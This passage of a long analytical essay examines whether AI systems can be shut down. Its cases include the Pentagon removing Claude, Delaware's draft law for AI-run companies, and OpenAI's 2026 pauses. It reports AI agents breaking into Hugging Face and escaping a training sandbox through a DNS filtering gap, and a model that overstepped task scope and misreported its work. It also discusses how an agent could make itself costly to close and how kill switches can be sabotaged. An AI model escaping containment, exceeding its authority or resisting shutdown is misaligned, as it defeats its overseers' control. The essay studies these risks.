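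In its October petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic complains that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need to show any bad motive. If that is right, the government has gained a powerful off switch for AI suppliers and could use it against a company for being too cautious.

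### Gradual disempowerment and entanglement

Some researchers expect dependence to remove people's control over AI even if no AI system ever tries to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. A government that relies on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content.

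If AI does the work instead, the second kind of influence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues expect the first to weaken with it, because people who contribute little have little to bargain with. They compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Trouble in one area also spreads to others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying. All of this could happen even if every AI system involved did exactly what its user asked.

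*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a similar process from the standpoint of national security. It begins with self-reinforcing dependence, as AI speeds up an organisation's work until only more AI can keep pace. Entanglement follows, when markets and infrastructure cannot do without AI and people have lost the skills to take over. The paper compares this to the power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. Finally, people cede authority to AI. No government dares to give up military AI because its army would be weaker than rival armies, and a series of decisions that seem sensible leaves AI in effective control.

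The Pentagon's experience fits the early part of this account. Staff adopted Claude because it was useful, built on it, and resisted losing it. The later part fits less well, because the entanglement turned out to be reversible within months. But Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction is about armies giving up AI altogether, which the Pentagon never considered, since it was adding other models while it removed Claude.

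Kulveit and colleagues value human officials' freedom to question or delay an order, because it keeps a state tied to its people. In this case officials used that freedom to hold on to an AI system, which the argument does not lead one to expect.

One objection to the comparison with the power grid is that people depend on electricity without being ruled by it. The objection is a good one for an AI that only does what a utility does, such as converting speech to text. It is less reassuring where the system makes choices, because an organisation that can't remove the system may also have to live with those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say at what point reliance on a utility turns into this second kind of reliance.

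### How a fallback disappears

An organisation can remove an AI system cheaply if it has something to fall back on. Combining the two theories with what happened at the Pentagon suggests how it loses that:

1. Staff move their work to the system because it is quicker.
2. They build on it. Prompts, workflows and other programs come to assume one model's habits, as parts of Maven did.
3. Managers stop paying for the old method. Software licences lapse, and customers or commanders get used to the new speed. Competitors are doing the same, so going back looks reckless.
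4. People stop practising. They remember how to do the job but are slower at it and miss more.
5. Nobody trains successors. Kulveit and colleagues call an early form of this "anticipatory disinvestment": firms and students stop investing in a skill once they expect AI to take it over. This can begin before any AI does the job well.

The later steps are harder to undo. Programmers can rebuild a workflow in months, but training a specialist takes years and requires someone who still has the skills to teach. The Pentagon had reached the second step and was probably far from the fifth. When the order came, Claude had been on its classified networks for at most about a year and a half, and staff still knew how to use ordinary tools such as Excel.

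### Skill loss among Polish doctors

In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues tried to measure the fourth step at four Polish centres that perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that points out possible growths on the screen. From then on, whether a doctor had its help depended on the date of the examination.

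The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its arrival and the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a benign growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). If the two groups of patients were alike, doctors working without AI after it arrived were missing adenomas in about one additional patient in 17. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

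The statistical margin is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, but the bigger worry is that nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but other things may have changed between the periods. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, and busier doctors may find less. Even with the AI's help, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found alone before it arrived. Such tools usually raise the rate, so something besides lost skill probably lowered it. The study also did not follow the doctors for long enough to see whether they recovered. It gives reason to take skill loss seriously, but it does not reliably show how large or lasting the loss is.

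### Keeping a way back

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much people still decide, for instance by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also want limits on AI's influence and stronger human control over institutions, but concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. A single organisation has an easier problem because it can keep an independent fallback, retain people who know the work, and practise removing the system.

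The Pentagon has chosen the first of these. Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the quarrel with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind. Having several models helps if a supplier fails, withdraws or falls out with the government, but if the models share a fault, the fallback has to be older software or people. Claude's removal would have been far harder without OpenAI and xAI, which is some evidence that alternatives help. Nobody has yet tested whether the new arrangement would make the next removal quicker.

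Suppose the freight company from the earlier example spends $260,000 a year to keep a few dispatchers in practice, and this reduces the cost of stopping its agent after two years from $6 million to $800,000. The company saves $5.2 million each time it has to stop the agent, so the dispatchers pay for themselves if the chance of that is above 5% a year. Stopping the faulty agent would also be justified at a 1.6% chance of disaster, down from 12%. The fault carried a 2% risk, so managers who count everyone's losses would now switch the agent off.

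In most years the dispatchers look like a waste of money, and a competitor without them can charge less. A rule that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. US regulators did something similar after the 2008 financial crisis, when they began requiring large banks to plan for their own orderly failure.

It is less certain that practice preserves skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft well, even those who seldom flew by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. The Polish doctors still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, far more practice than most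 organisations would pay for, and their results without it fell anyway. If lost skill caused much of that fall, a weekly session without the system won't be enough to prevent it.

Rehearsed removal means switching a system off for a team or for a day to find out what stops working. Netflix has long used a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, so that engineers design services to survive the loss. This is good evidence that rehearsal works for software, but weaker evidence for offices, where people can hide the problem by working late or using the AI on their own phones. The Air Force's contractors had three weeks to list the places where they used Claude, and a rehearsal would at least have given them that list in advance.

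## Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI agents

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because companies, unlike Claude, are legal persons. Delaware is considering a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, which would bring the agent closer to a company's legal position. The agent would own nothing, and state officials could close the company more easily than an ordinary one. But once the company has its own contracts and debts, more people stand to lose if it closes.

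### The proposal and its progress

*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that nearly 2.3 million businesses are legally based in Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. Other states often copy its company law. In July 2025 the Delaware Department of State announced a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which officials can waive some of the usual rules (*Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*, 2025). A state committee studied the idea for a year and proposed a bill in June 2026, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026). Two months earlier, Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, had replied "On it!" to a post by the billionaire Mark Cuban saying that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency.

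Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, and John Nay, who runs the start-up Norm Ai, presented the plan to a wider audience on 14 July. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* that agents will do business whatever the law says, so the law should give them a recognisable form. AIC stands for "artificial intelligence company".

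On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Meyer for documents on safety assessments and on industry's role in the proposal. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he also warned of possible federal legislation to restrict what states do with AI. On 19 November, Quinn reported that the proposal was still a draft and that nobody had introduced it in the state legislature. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027. The proposal would need a three-fifths vote in each chamber because it includes a new tax.

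### What the company could own and do

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a 36-page draft dated 2 June, would let an AIC own property, make contracts and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who wrote most of the draft, told Spotlight Delaware that an AIC could do anything a company can do. When the reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but doubted that any company would try it.

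Every AIC must have exactly one member, the legal term for its owner. During the trial, the member must be another Delaware company or similar entity, because the draft does not let individuals apply. The member must provide the money and name a human representative. The member also owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, and can retrain or replace the agent.

The agent must record every action it takes and stay within a stated purpose. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose that it is part of a temporary test, that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the whole programme up to 30.

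Fraud and many other wrongs depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, which is hard to establish for software. The draft therefore presumes that the agent knows any fact it can derive from its training, which covers a great deal for a model trained on much of the internet. It also presumes that the agent intends the reasonably foreseeable results of its actions.

### Who pays when the agent does harm

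The AIC's debts would be its own, and the member would normally lose only what it had invested. Zeberkiewicz describes this limited liability as the incentive for joining the trial. The member would still be liable if it used the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or if it allowed business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. The protection would also be weaker if the AIC was short of capital when it caused harm.

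Under the draft, an AIC has enough capital if it can pay its debts on time and has enough money for its line of business. Its assets must also exceed its debts by a minimum amount that the secretary of state sets, and it must hold at least that much in cash or near-cash. If the minimum is $100,000, an AIC with $550,000 in assets and $400,000 in debts meets the asset and cash requirements as long as it holds $100,000 in cash or near-cash. If its agent then makes a mistake on a job and a customer has a valid claim for $1 million, the AIC needs more than $1.5 million in assets but has only $550,000.

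The draft also requires the member to contribute enough to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. Read literally, the duty would make the member pay in that $950,000, most of the loss the shield was supposed to spare it. The drafters presumably did not intend this, and a court might read the duty more narrowly. According to Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, the law professor Ann Lipton has doubted that the shield would work at all. Jenkins himself asked why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, from liability.

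Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the shield looked too generous and poorly justified. Whether it is too generous depends heavily on the minimum capital, which the draft leaves blank. A minimum of $10,000 would do very little to protect the public from an agent that can sign contracts all day, while $10 million would keep out nearly everyone except large companies.

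### The company without members

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez present the AIC as an alternative to something that may already be possible. In 2023 Nay and the law professor Daniel Gervais published an essay in *Science*, "Artificial intelligence and interspecific law". It argued that several states have no clear legal bar to a company that an AI runs by itself. The idea goes back to Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, who described a method in articles from 2014 onwards. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a flexible form whose owners can write most of its rules themselves:

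1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement, the contract that governs an LLC, under which the company does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person transfers the software, the computer it runs on and some money to the company.
4. The person withdraws. The company now has no members, but its operating agreement still tells it to follow the software.

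If this works, the software controls a legal person. It can have the company rent servers, hire a lawyer or pay a contractor, and no owner can tell it to stop.

Much depends on whether the LLC still exists after the fourth step. Under a model statute that many states have used, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can override, because it is not on the statute's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. As a fallback, he suggested two LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member but no human members.

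The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018) that LLC law does not permit this. Critics have a good argument in the model statute, which defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members. Once no members are left, it is doubtful that anything still binds the company to the software. Judges could also reject the arrangement on the ground that legislators wrote these laws for people doing business together, not to free software from its owners. Bayern answered such objections in "Are Autonomous Entities Possible?" (2019), arguing that courts usually enforce LLC agreements as written and that discomfort with a result is not a legal reason to reject it.

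No court appears to have decided the question. Bayern has the stronger argument about the list of unchangeable rules, but only a bold judge would accept it, and anyone who invested heavily in such a company would be betting on getting one. The uncertainty alone would probably deter most banks and landlords who knew about it from dealing with the company.

In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), the law professor Lynn LoPucki warned that American states rarely find out who controls the companies they register, so software could run one without anyone noticing. He also expected states to compete for registration fees by offering lenient rules.

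Delaware's draft rules out Bayern's method for AICs. An AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member, and the operating agreement cannot override this. One AIC also cannot own another, which blocks the version that relies on circular ownership. But an AIC's member can still be an ordinary LLC, and the draft does not change LLC law. Someone who wanted to create a company without people could ignore the trial and try Bayern's method with an ordinary LLC.

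### How an AIC could be closed

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that officials could suspend an AIC, revoke its authorisation and ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve it. The Delaware General Assembly draft goes further and lets the secretary of state order the dissolution herself.

| Who acts | What they can do | How the decision could be contested |
|---|---|---|
| The member | Replace the agent or dissolve the AIC, without giving a reason | The operating agreement might restrict dissolution |
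| The secretary of state | Suspend or end the test and order the AIC to dissolve, on reasonable grounds to suspect a breach or harm to the state's interests | An appeal to the supervising committee, which the secretary chairs |
| A creditor, the secretary or the attorney general | Ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the AIC for cause, such as too little capital or unlawful activity | A defence in court, which can choose a milder remedy |
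| Nobody; it is automatic | The AIC dissolves if its member goes bankrupt or is itself dissolved | None in the draft |

The draft rules out any further appeal of the committee's decision, but a member could still try a constitutional claim, because American courts treat companies as persons entitled to due process. Even so, an official who suspected that an agent was dangerous could act before having to argue the case, which the Pentagon's critics of Claude could not do.

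The agent would have little legal power to resist closure. Under the draft, only the member may bring a case in the AIC's name to enforce its rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that agents might file lawsuits. If the final law keeps the draft's rule, an agent that wanted to fight its closure would first have to persuade the member.

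Applicants must also swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent, and describe the emergency measures they would use. The draft does not require them to demonstrate either, though a rehearsal before the trial begins would be better evidence than a sworn statement.

A gap in the draft could make an AIC harder to close. The draft lists the grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement cannot change, but the list omits the member's own right to dissolve the company. The agreement also sets the conditions for its own amendment. A founder who wanted to protect an agent could apparently give up the right to dissolve the AIC and make that decision very hard to reverse. This would achieve little during the trial, because officials could still step in and the trial would end within two years. The gap would matter much more in a permanent law, though the drafters could fix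 it with one line.

### Who would lose by the closure

Dissolving a company takes longer than stopping a program. An AIC that was closing would have to collect its assets, pay its debts and give any remainder to its member. The draft lets it set a deadline for claims from known creditors, but must give them at least 120 days. If the AIC rejects a claim, the creditor has another 90 days to sue. Some other claims could be made up to three years after the AIC publishes a notice. The AIC may also keep trading for a "reasonable time" if that raises the value of its assets.

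That last rule would give creditors a reason to oppose a sudden shutdown. The AIC in the example had $550,000 in assets and $400,000 in debts before its agent botched the job. Many of those assets are probably worth more to a working business than to a buyer at auction. If a quick sale brings in $300,000, creditors get 75 cents on the dollar, but after three more months of trading they might get everything. A landlord or supplier in that position would want a slow closure whatever the agent had done, and customers in the middle of a contract probably would too.

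These costs arise unintentionally, as they did at the Pentagon. An agent could also raise them on purpose by borrowing more, signing longer contracts or hiring people in a legislator's district. Each step would look like ordinary growth, so someone reviewing the log of its actions might find nothing wrong.

However, the legal form could make the agent itself easier to switch off, because the contracts and property would belong to the AIC, which can carry on under a new manager. Stopping the agent would be like dismissing a company's chief executive. Under the draft, a member that stops the agent has 30 days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime. Creditors and customers would have much less to fear, since the company that owes them money or work would still exist. The weak point is the 30 days, because a member that has never run the business may be unable to do so for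 a month, whereas the Pentagon's staff could go back to Excel.

Delaware would also have a financial stake in the programme. Company taxes and fees bring the state more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "really a huge benefit" to the state's finances. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 20,000 of them would bring in $20 million, or about 1% of that $2 billion. That would hardly deter a governor from ending the programme, but a governor would be more reluctant if AICs provided a tenth of the state's company revenue.

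Outsiders would struggle to judge whether an AIC should close, because under the draft, Delaware's freedom-of-information law would not cover records that regulators obtain from companies in the trial. Quinn identifies this exemption as the proposal's big transparency question. The committee must publish a final report, but that comes after the last test has ended.

### Corporations as a precedent

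Corporations are legal persons without bodies, and some have been very hard to close. In 1773, the East India Company needed a government loan of £1.4 million to survive, and many members of the British Parliament owned its stock. Unlike most companies, it had an army, and it governed much of India until 1858. It was not dissolved until 1874.

The prosecution of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen is a modern case that is closer to the problem with AI. In 2002 American prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. The firm collapsed, and about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had never worked on Enron's accounts, lost their jobs. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save those jobs. Under Justice Department guidelines, prosecutors should consider the harm that charging a company would do to employees, shareholders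 and others who did nothing wrong. Prosecutors now often settle with large companies in return for fines and promises of reform.

Fears that a conviction will destroy a company may be exaggerated. The lawyer Gabriel Markoff examined convictions of publicly traded companies from 2001 to 2010 and found none that had failed because of its conviction. Such fears can protect a company even when they are unfounded, and exaggerated predictions of chaos could similarly protect an AI system from being switched off.

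The comparison with corporations fails in an important respect, because a corporation acts through people, who can refuse an order, talk to a journalist or go to prison. In *The Personhood Predicament*, a podcast from the law firm Paul, Weiss, Caravello and Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, say that somebody may lose a job or a bonus when a court punishes a corporation, whereas the owner of an AIC that does wrong can switch off the agent and start another. Caravello doubts that the public would find this satisfying. Forrest adds that a corporation has no desires apart from those of its people, but an AI might develop its own.

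An AIC would also lack the large workforce that corporations tend to have. Politicians rescue carmakers partly because car workers vote. An AIC with one owner and no employees would have few defenders apart from its creditors and customers, and might be easier to close than a human business of the same size.

### The case for registering agents

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue mainly that registering an AI agent lets people find and sue it. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state committee, told its June meeting that Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its trading platforms, and that nobody was clearly accountable when agents did damage. If the United States offers agents no legal form, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez expect the agents' business to move offshore, beyond the reach of US courts.

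Scott Shambaugh had trouble finding out who ran the agent that attacked him, which shows why registration would be useful. An AIC would have a registered address, a human contact and some money to pay damages. But the trial is voluntary, and an operator who wants to stay anonymous won't apply, so the state would mostly supervise people who were already easy to find. The rule Shambaugh wanted, which ties every agent to its operator, would help more.

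Agents can also run businesses without a new type of company. Quinn describes Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco where an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired staff since April 2026. If Luna cheats a supplier, the supplier can already pursue whoever owns the shop. An AIC would add public safeguards (the log, the compulsory capital and the secretary's power to close the company) and in exchange would protect the owner from most of its debts. That could be a fair exchange, but the people behind the agent would be less liable than they might be under existing law.

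The law article *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version of the idea, an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run. It separates two problems. The first is connecting an AI's actions to a human who can answer for them. The second is telling AI agents apart, since millions of them may share one model, and grouping them into lasting units with stable goals. Both problems matter for shutdown. A court that orders an agent shut down has to know whether the order covers a copy on another server or the updated version that replaced the agent last week. Delaware's draft avoids much of this difficulty by regulating the company and treating the agent as a manager that can change.

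The supporters have a financial interest too. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the programme, and that Nay's company sells AI compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework. This is a good reason to want the safety assessments that Comer requested, though it doesn't make the supporters' argument wrong.

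### Bans, an invitation and Harari's warning

By contrast, Idaho (2022), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026) have laws that deny AI legal personhood, according to Forrest and Caravello. Idaho's and Utah's laws also deny it to animals and features of the natural environment. Other countries have granted personhood to a river or a mountain so that somebody can sue to protect it.

These laws would probably not stop an AIC, because the legal person in Delaware's draft is the company. Idaho's law expressly preserves the status of corporations and other entities recognised before July 2022. Forrest notes that somebody could form a corporation whose only asset is an AI model and let the model act through it, and she doubts that the bans are "ironclad" against that. An Ohio bill addresses the problem much more directly by forbidding AI systems to own property or serve as an officer, director or manager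 of a company. It would also make the owner or user responsible for any harm. The bill has long been stuck in committee.

Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to attract the kind of company that Ohio's bill would forbid. In a June 2026 Financial Times article headlined "Argentina invites AI to free itself", he proposed "automated companies" that AI systems could operate without human employees. According to Forrest and Caravello, he argues that the corporation, with its limits on liability, led to major economic innovation, and that companies run by AI need similar limits to be useful. This argument supports protecting investors more than it supports removing the humans in charge, since investors can have limited liability in a company that people run.

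The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied to Milei in the same newspaper, warning that legal status would give AI a "master key" to financial, economic and political systems, and that a country that granted that status could end up ruled by non-human corporations. Harari has also warned that AI companies could fund politicians. An AI that controlled a company could spend its profits on candidates who favoured more rights for AI, then use those rights to make more money.

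Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American corporations have been allowed to spend unlimited sums on political advertising, provided they do not coordinate it with a candidate. They still cannot give money directly to candidates for federal office. Delaware's draft does not mention political spending, so an AIC could presumably pay for political advertisements if its stated purpose covered them.

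Harari's scenario also needs an AI that earns a great deal and has no owner who would prefer to keep the profits. The evidence so far doesn't point to high earnings, as the agents on iLands struggled to make $20. Under Delaware's draft, the owner could take the profits or close the company. Harari's warning applies much more strongly to a company without members, or to a permanent law that let owners sign away their control. Even then, human owners would probably be the first to spend money defending such companies, since they would have good reason to lobby for a profitable business. Lawmakers could easily reduce the risk by banning political spending by any company that an AI manages.

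People who want to give an AI some of the benefits of personhood can do so through private arrangements before any of these laws pass. The Truth Collective, for example, already holds money and property on behalf of Truth Terminal.

### An AI with a government office

Albania has given an AI a formal title without making it a legal person. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed Diella, a virtual assistant on the government's public services website, as a minister responsible for public procurement. Rama said this would make public tenders free of corruption. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and government staff maintain the software. People therefore choose Diella's instructions and the information it sees, and a person has to give its decisions legal effect. Removing Diella might be embarrassing, since Rama promoted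 the appointment around the world. But Diella has no property, creditors or contracts of its own, so the government could switch it off without first settling anybody's claims.

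## OpenAI's pauses of 2026: systems that were stopped

In 2026 OpenAI stopped several of its own AI systems, apparently without an outside order. For two weeks in August it halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, and it cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. These decisions are the strongest evidence against the view that developers will not switch off their systems. But few people outside OpenAI had used the models it stopped, and ChatGPT stayed on throughout.

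### What OpenAI stopped

| | August pause | September pause | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and a coming model looked dangerously good at hacking | An agent in training reached the internet | Worse results than its predecessor in two safety evaluations |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | The release planned for October |
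| What kept running | Smaller training runs, and public products | ChatGPT and the public API | The GPT-6 models already on sale |
| Known cost | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | Up to eleven days, and one abandoned training run | A delay of a month or so |

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. Meanwhile, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level defined in the company's safety rules.

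According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the break-in by immediately stopping research jobs in which a frontier model could run code or use tools to get online, then reviewing them one by one. The two-week pause gave it time to strengthen its research systems and extend its monitoring. The largest planned run was still on hold when OpenAI announced the measures on 18 August. The new monitoring is also a continuing expense, adding roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

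A much smaller incident led to the September pause. An agent was learning to answer research questions from a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), it tried to reach a search engine directly and failed. It then found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot.

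OpenAI considered this less serious than its earlier incidents, but its safety argument for the run had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, according to a company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run and later extended the pause to its other most capable models, which it announced on 25 September. It also abandoned the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company planned to start a new run and do more work on alignment (training a model to behave as intended).

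GPT-6.1 Astra was due to go into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it was worse than its predecessor at staying within the authorised scope of a task and at reporting what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected it to be much better at working without human help. Both faults are more dangerous in a model that works unsupervised, because nobody is watching when it exceeds its instructions, and its own report may hide this. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

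OpenAI announced both pauses in its own name, at a time when it was under pressure from politicians. In July two members of Congress introduced a bill that would let the homeland security secretary order a dangerous AI system slowed or shut down. On 18 September California's governor told state officials to advance a "kill switch" for frontier models. This pressure gave OpenAI a reason to stop, much as the lawsuits over GPT-4o gave it a reason to retire that model. The pauses are therefore better evidence that a developer will stop under scrutiny than that it will stop without it.

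### A switch that works in 35 seconds

In September, OpenAI took much longer to stop the agent than to notice it. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and employees took roughly two and a half hours to shut it down themselves.

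OpenAI had adopted a rule in August for the most serious alerts. If staff could not confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they were expected to pause the activity. If the September alert was in that category, staff took five times as long as the rule allowed, and it is unclear why.

By November, OpenAI had built a central system called Control Room, which tracks the jobs that use models across its research computers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) explains how it works:

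1. Other AI models monitor the reasoning and actions of the model at work. If they find a serious problem, they can send the job's identity number to Control Room.
2. Control Room marks the job as stopped.
3. A job has to keep asking for more output from the model. At its next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not.

The process takes up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone disables it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. An agent that sabotaged Control Room would therefore stop both itself and everyone else's research.

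日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job now stops automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. This matters more than the 35-second switch, which would have made little difference in September if people had still taken two and a half hours to use it. However, OpenAI had also expected an automatic stop in September, so regular tests of the current one would be more reassuring than its design.

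Control Room works only on computers that request its permission, so it would not work on a copy of a model running elsewhere. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but the public services have separate arrangements for taking a model down.

### Newman on the reasons people delay

Steve Newman expected far more hesitation. He published the essay *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* on the blog Second Thoughts just after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and then took him back. Newman treated the dismissal as an emergency stop that worked until pressure from others made the board undo it.

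He argues that whoever controls the button usually works among people who would suffer if it were pressed. Shareholders, employees and customers would know exactly what they had lost, while the benefit to everyone on Earth would be a slightly lower chance of a disaster that might never have happened. If the stop succeeds, there is no disaster to prove that it was necessary, so waiting for a little more information always seems reasonable. For example, as a storm developed in 2022, NASA's managers left the Artemis I rocket on its launch pad, hoping for a better forecast, until it was too late to move it.

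Newman also doubted that anyone would know how to switch a system off. Microsoft ran its own copies of GPT-4, so OpenAI could not have shut down every copy alone. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 and accidentally put it back online a week later.

OpenAI's managers stopped systems despite having most of the incentives against it that Newman lists. In September they did so because an agent had asked a chatbot some questions, long before any disaster. They have also adopted versions of several of his proposals, including a purpose-built switch and clearer criteria for using it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. This would move the burden of proof that Newman describes from the person who wants to stop to the person who wants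 to continue.

The 30-minute rule similarly makes stopping the default. In a short story at the end of Newman's essay, engineers ask to shut down a company's misbehaving agents, but the board gives them 24 hours to investigate first, and the agents use that time to hide.

Other parts of Newman's argument still hold. The August pause came only after agents had broken into another company, and the slow response in September shows that a rule for quick decisions does not guarantee them. Newman also wanted a truly independent body, probably part of government, to have the authority to shut an AI down, but OpenAI still decides when to stop and when to resume.

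A reader of the essay objected that Altman returned because the board never gave a convincing reason for dismissing him, and that switching off an AI would work if there was a good reason. The pauses support this objection. OpenAI could cite a break-in and a failed safety assumption, and no protest like the one that restored Altman seems to have followed. But a good reason may be harder to find when the evidence is ambiguous, which is when Newman expects people to wait.

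### Yudkowsky and Soares on ignored warnings

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are harsher in *Can we just pull the plug?*, another part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that companies have observed AIs planning to steal their own weights, but instead of taking the models offline, have dismissed each incident on the grounds that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or the test was contrived. As long as companies react this way, they argue, only the AI's lack of ability prevents an escape.

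OpenAI could have used both excuses in September, since the agent had reached nothing more important than a chatbot and was only trying to complete a training exercise. Instead, the company disclosed the incident, discarded the model and stopped related work. The claim is therefore no longer true as a description of how companies always behave.

The dismissal that Yudkowsky and Soares describe is more plausible as an account of how AI companies treat early signs. According to Axios, OpenAI saw warnings weeks before the Hugging Face break-in but paused only afterwards. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held, citing a 186-page risk report (The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). That may have been a sound judgement, but outsiders would struggle to tell it apart from that kind of dismissal.

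Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had got out of a badly configured test environment and reached real systems. 北京商报 reports that the company then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some training environments and paused non-essential training.

Yudkowsky and Soares are most worried about an AI that hides its plans until it has escaped, and the pauses do little to address that worry. OpenAI could stop the September agent because its monitors caught the agent within minutes. Those monitors rely partly on a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes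 to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. It is better to find such gaps through deliberate testing, but nobody can be sure that OpenAI found them all.

### Stopping models that few outsiders needed

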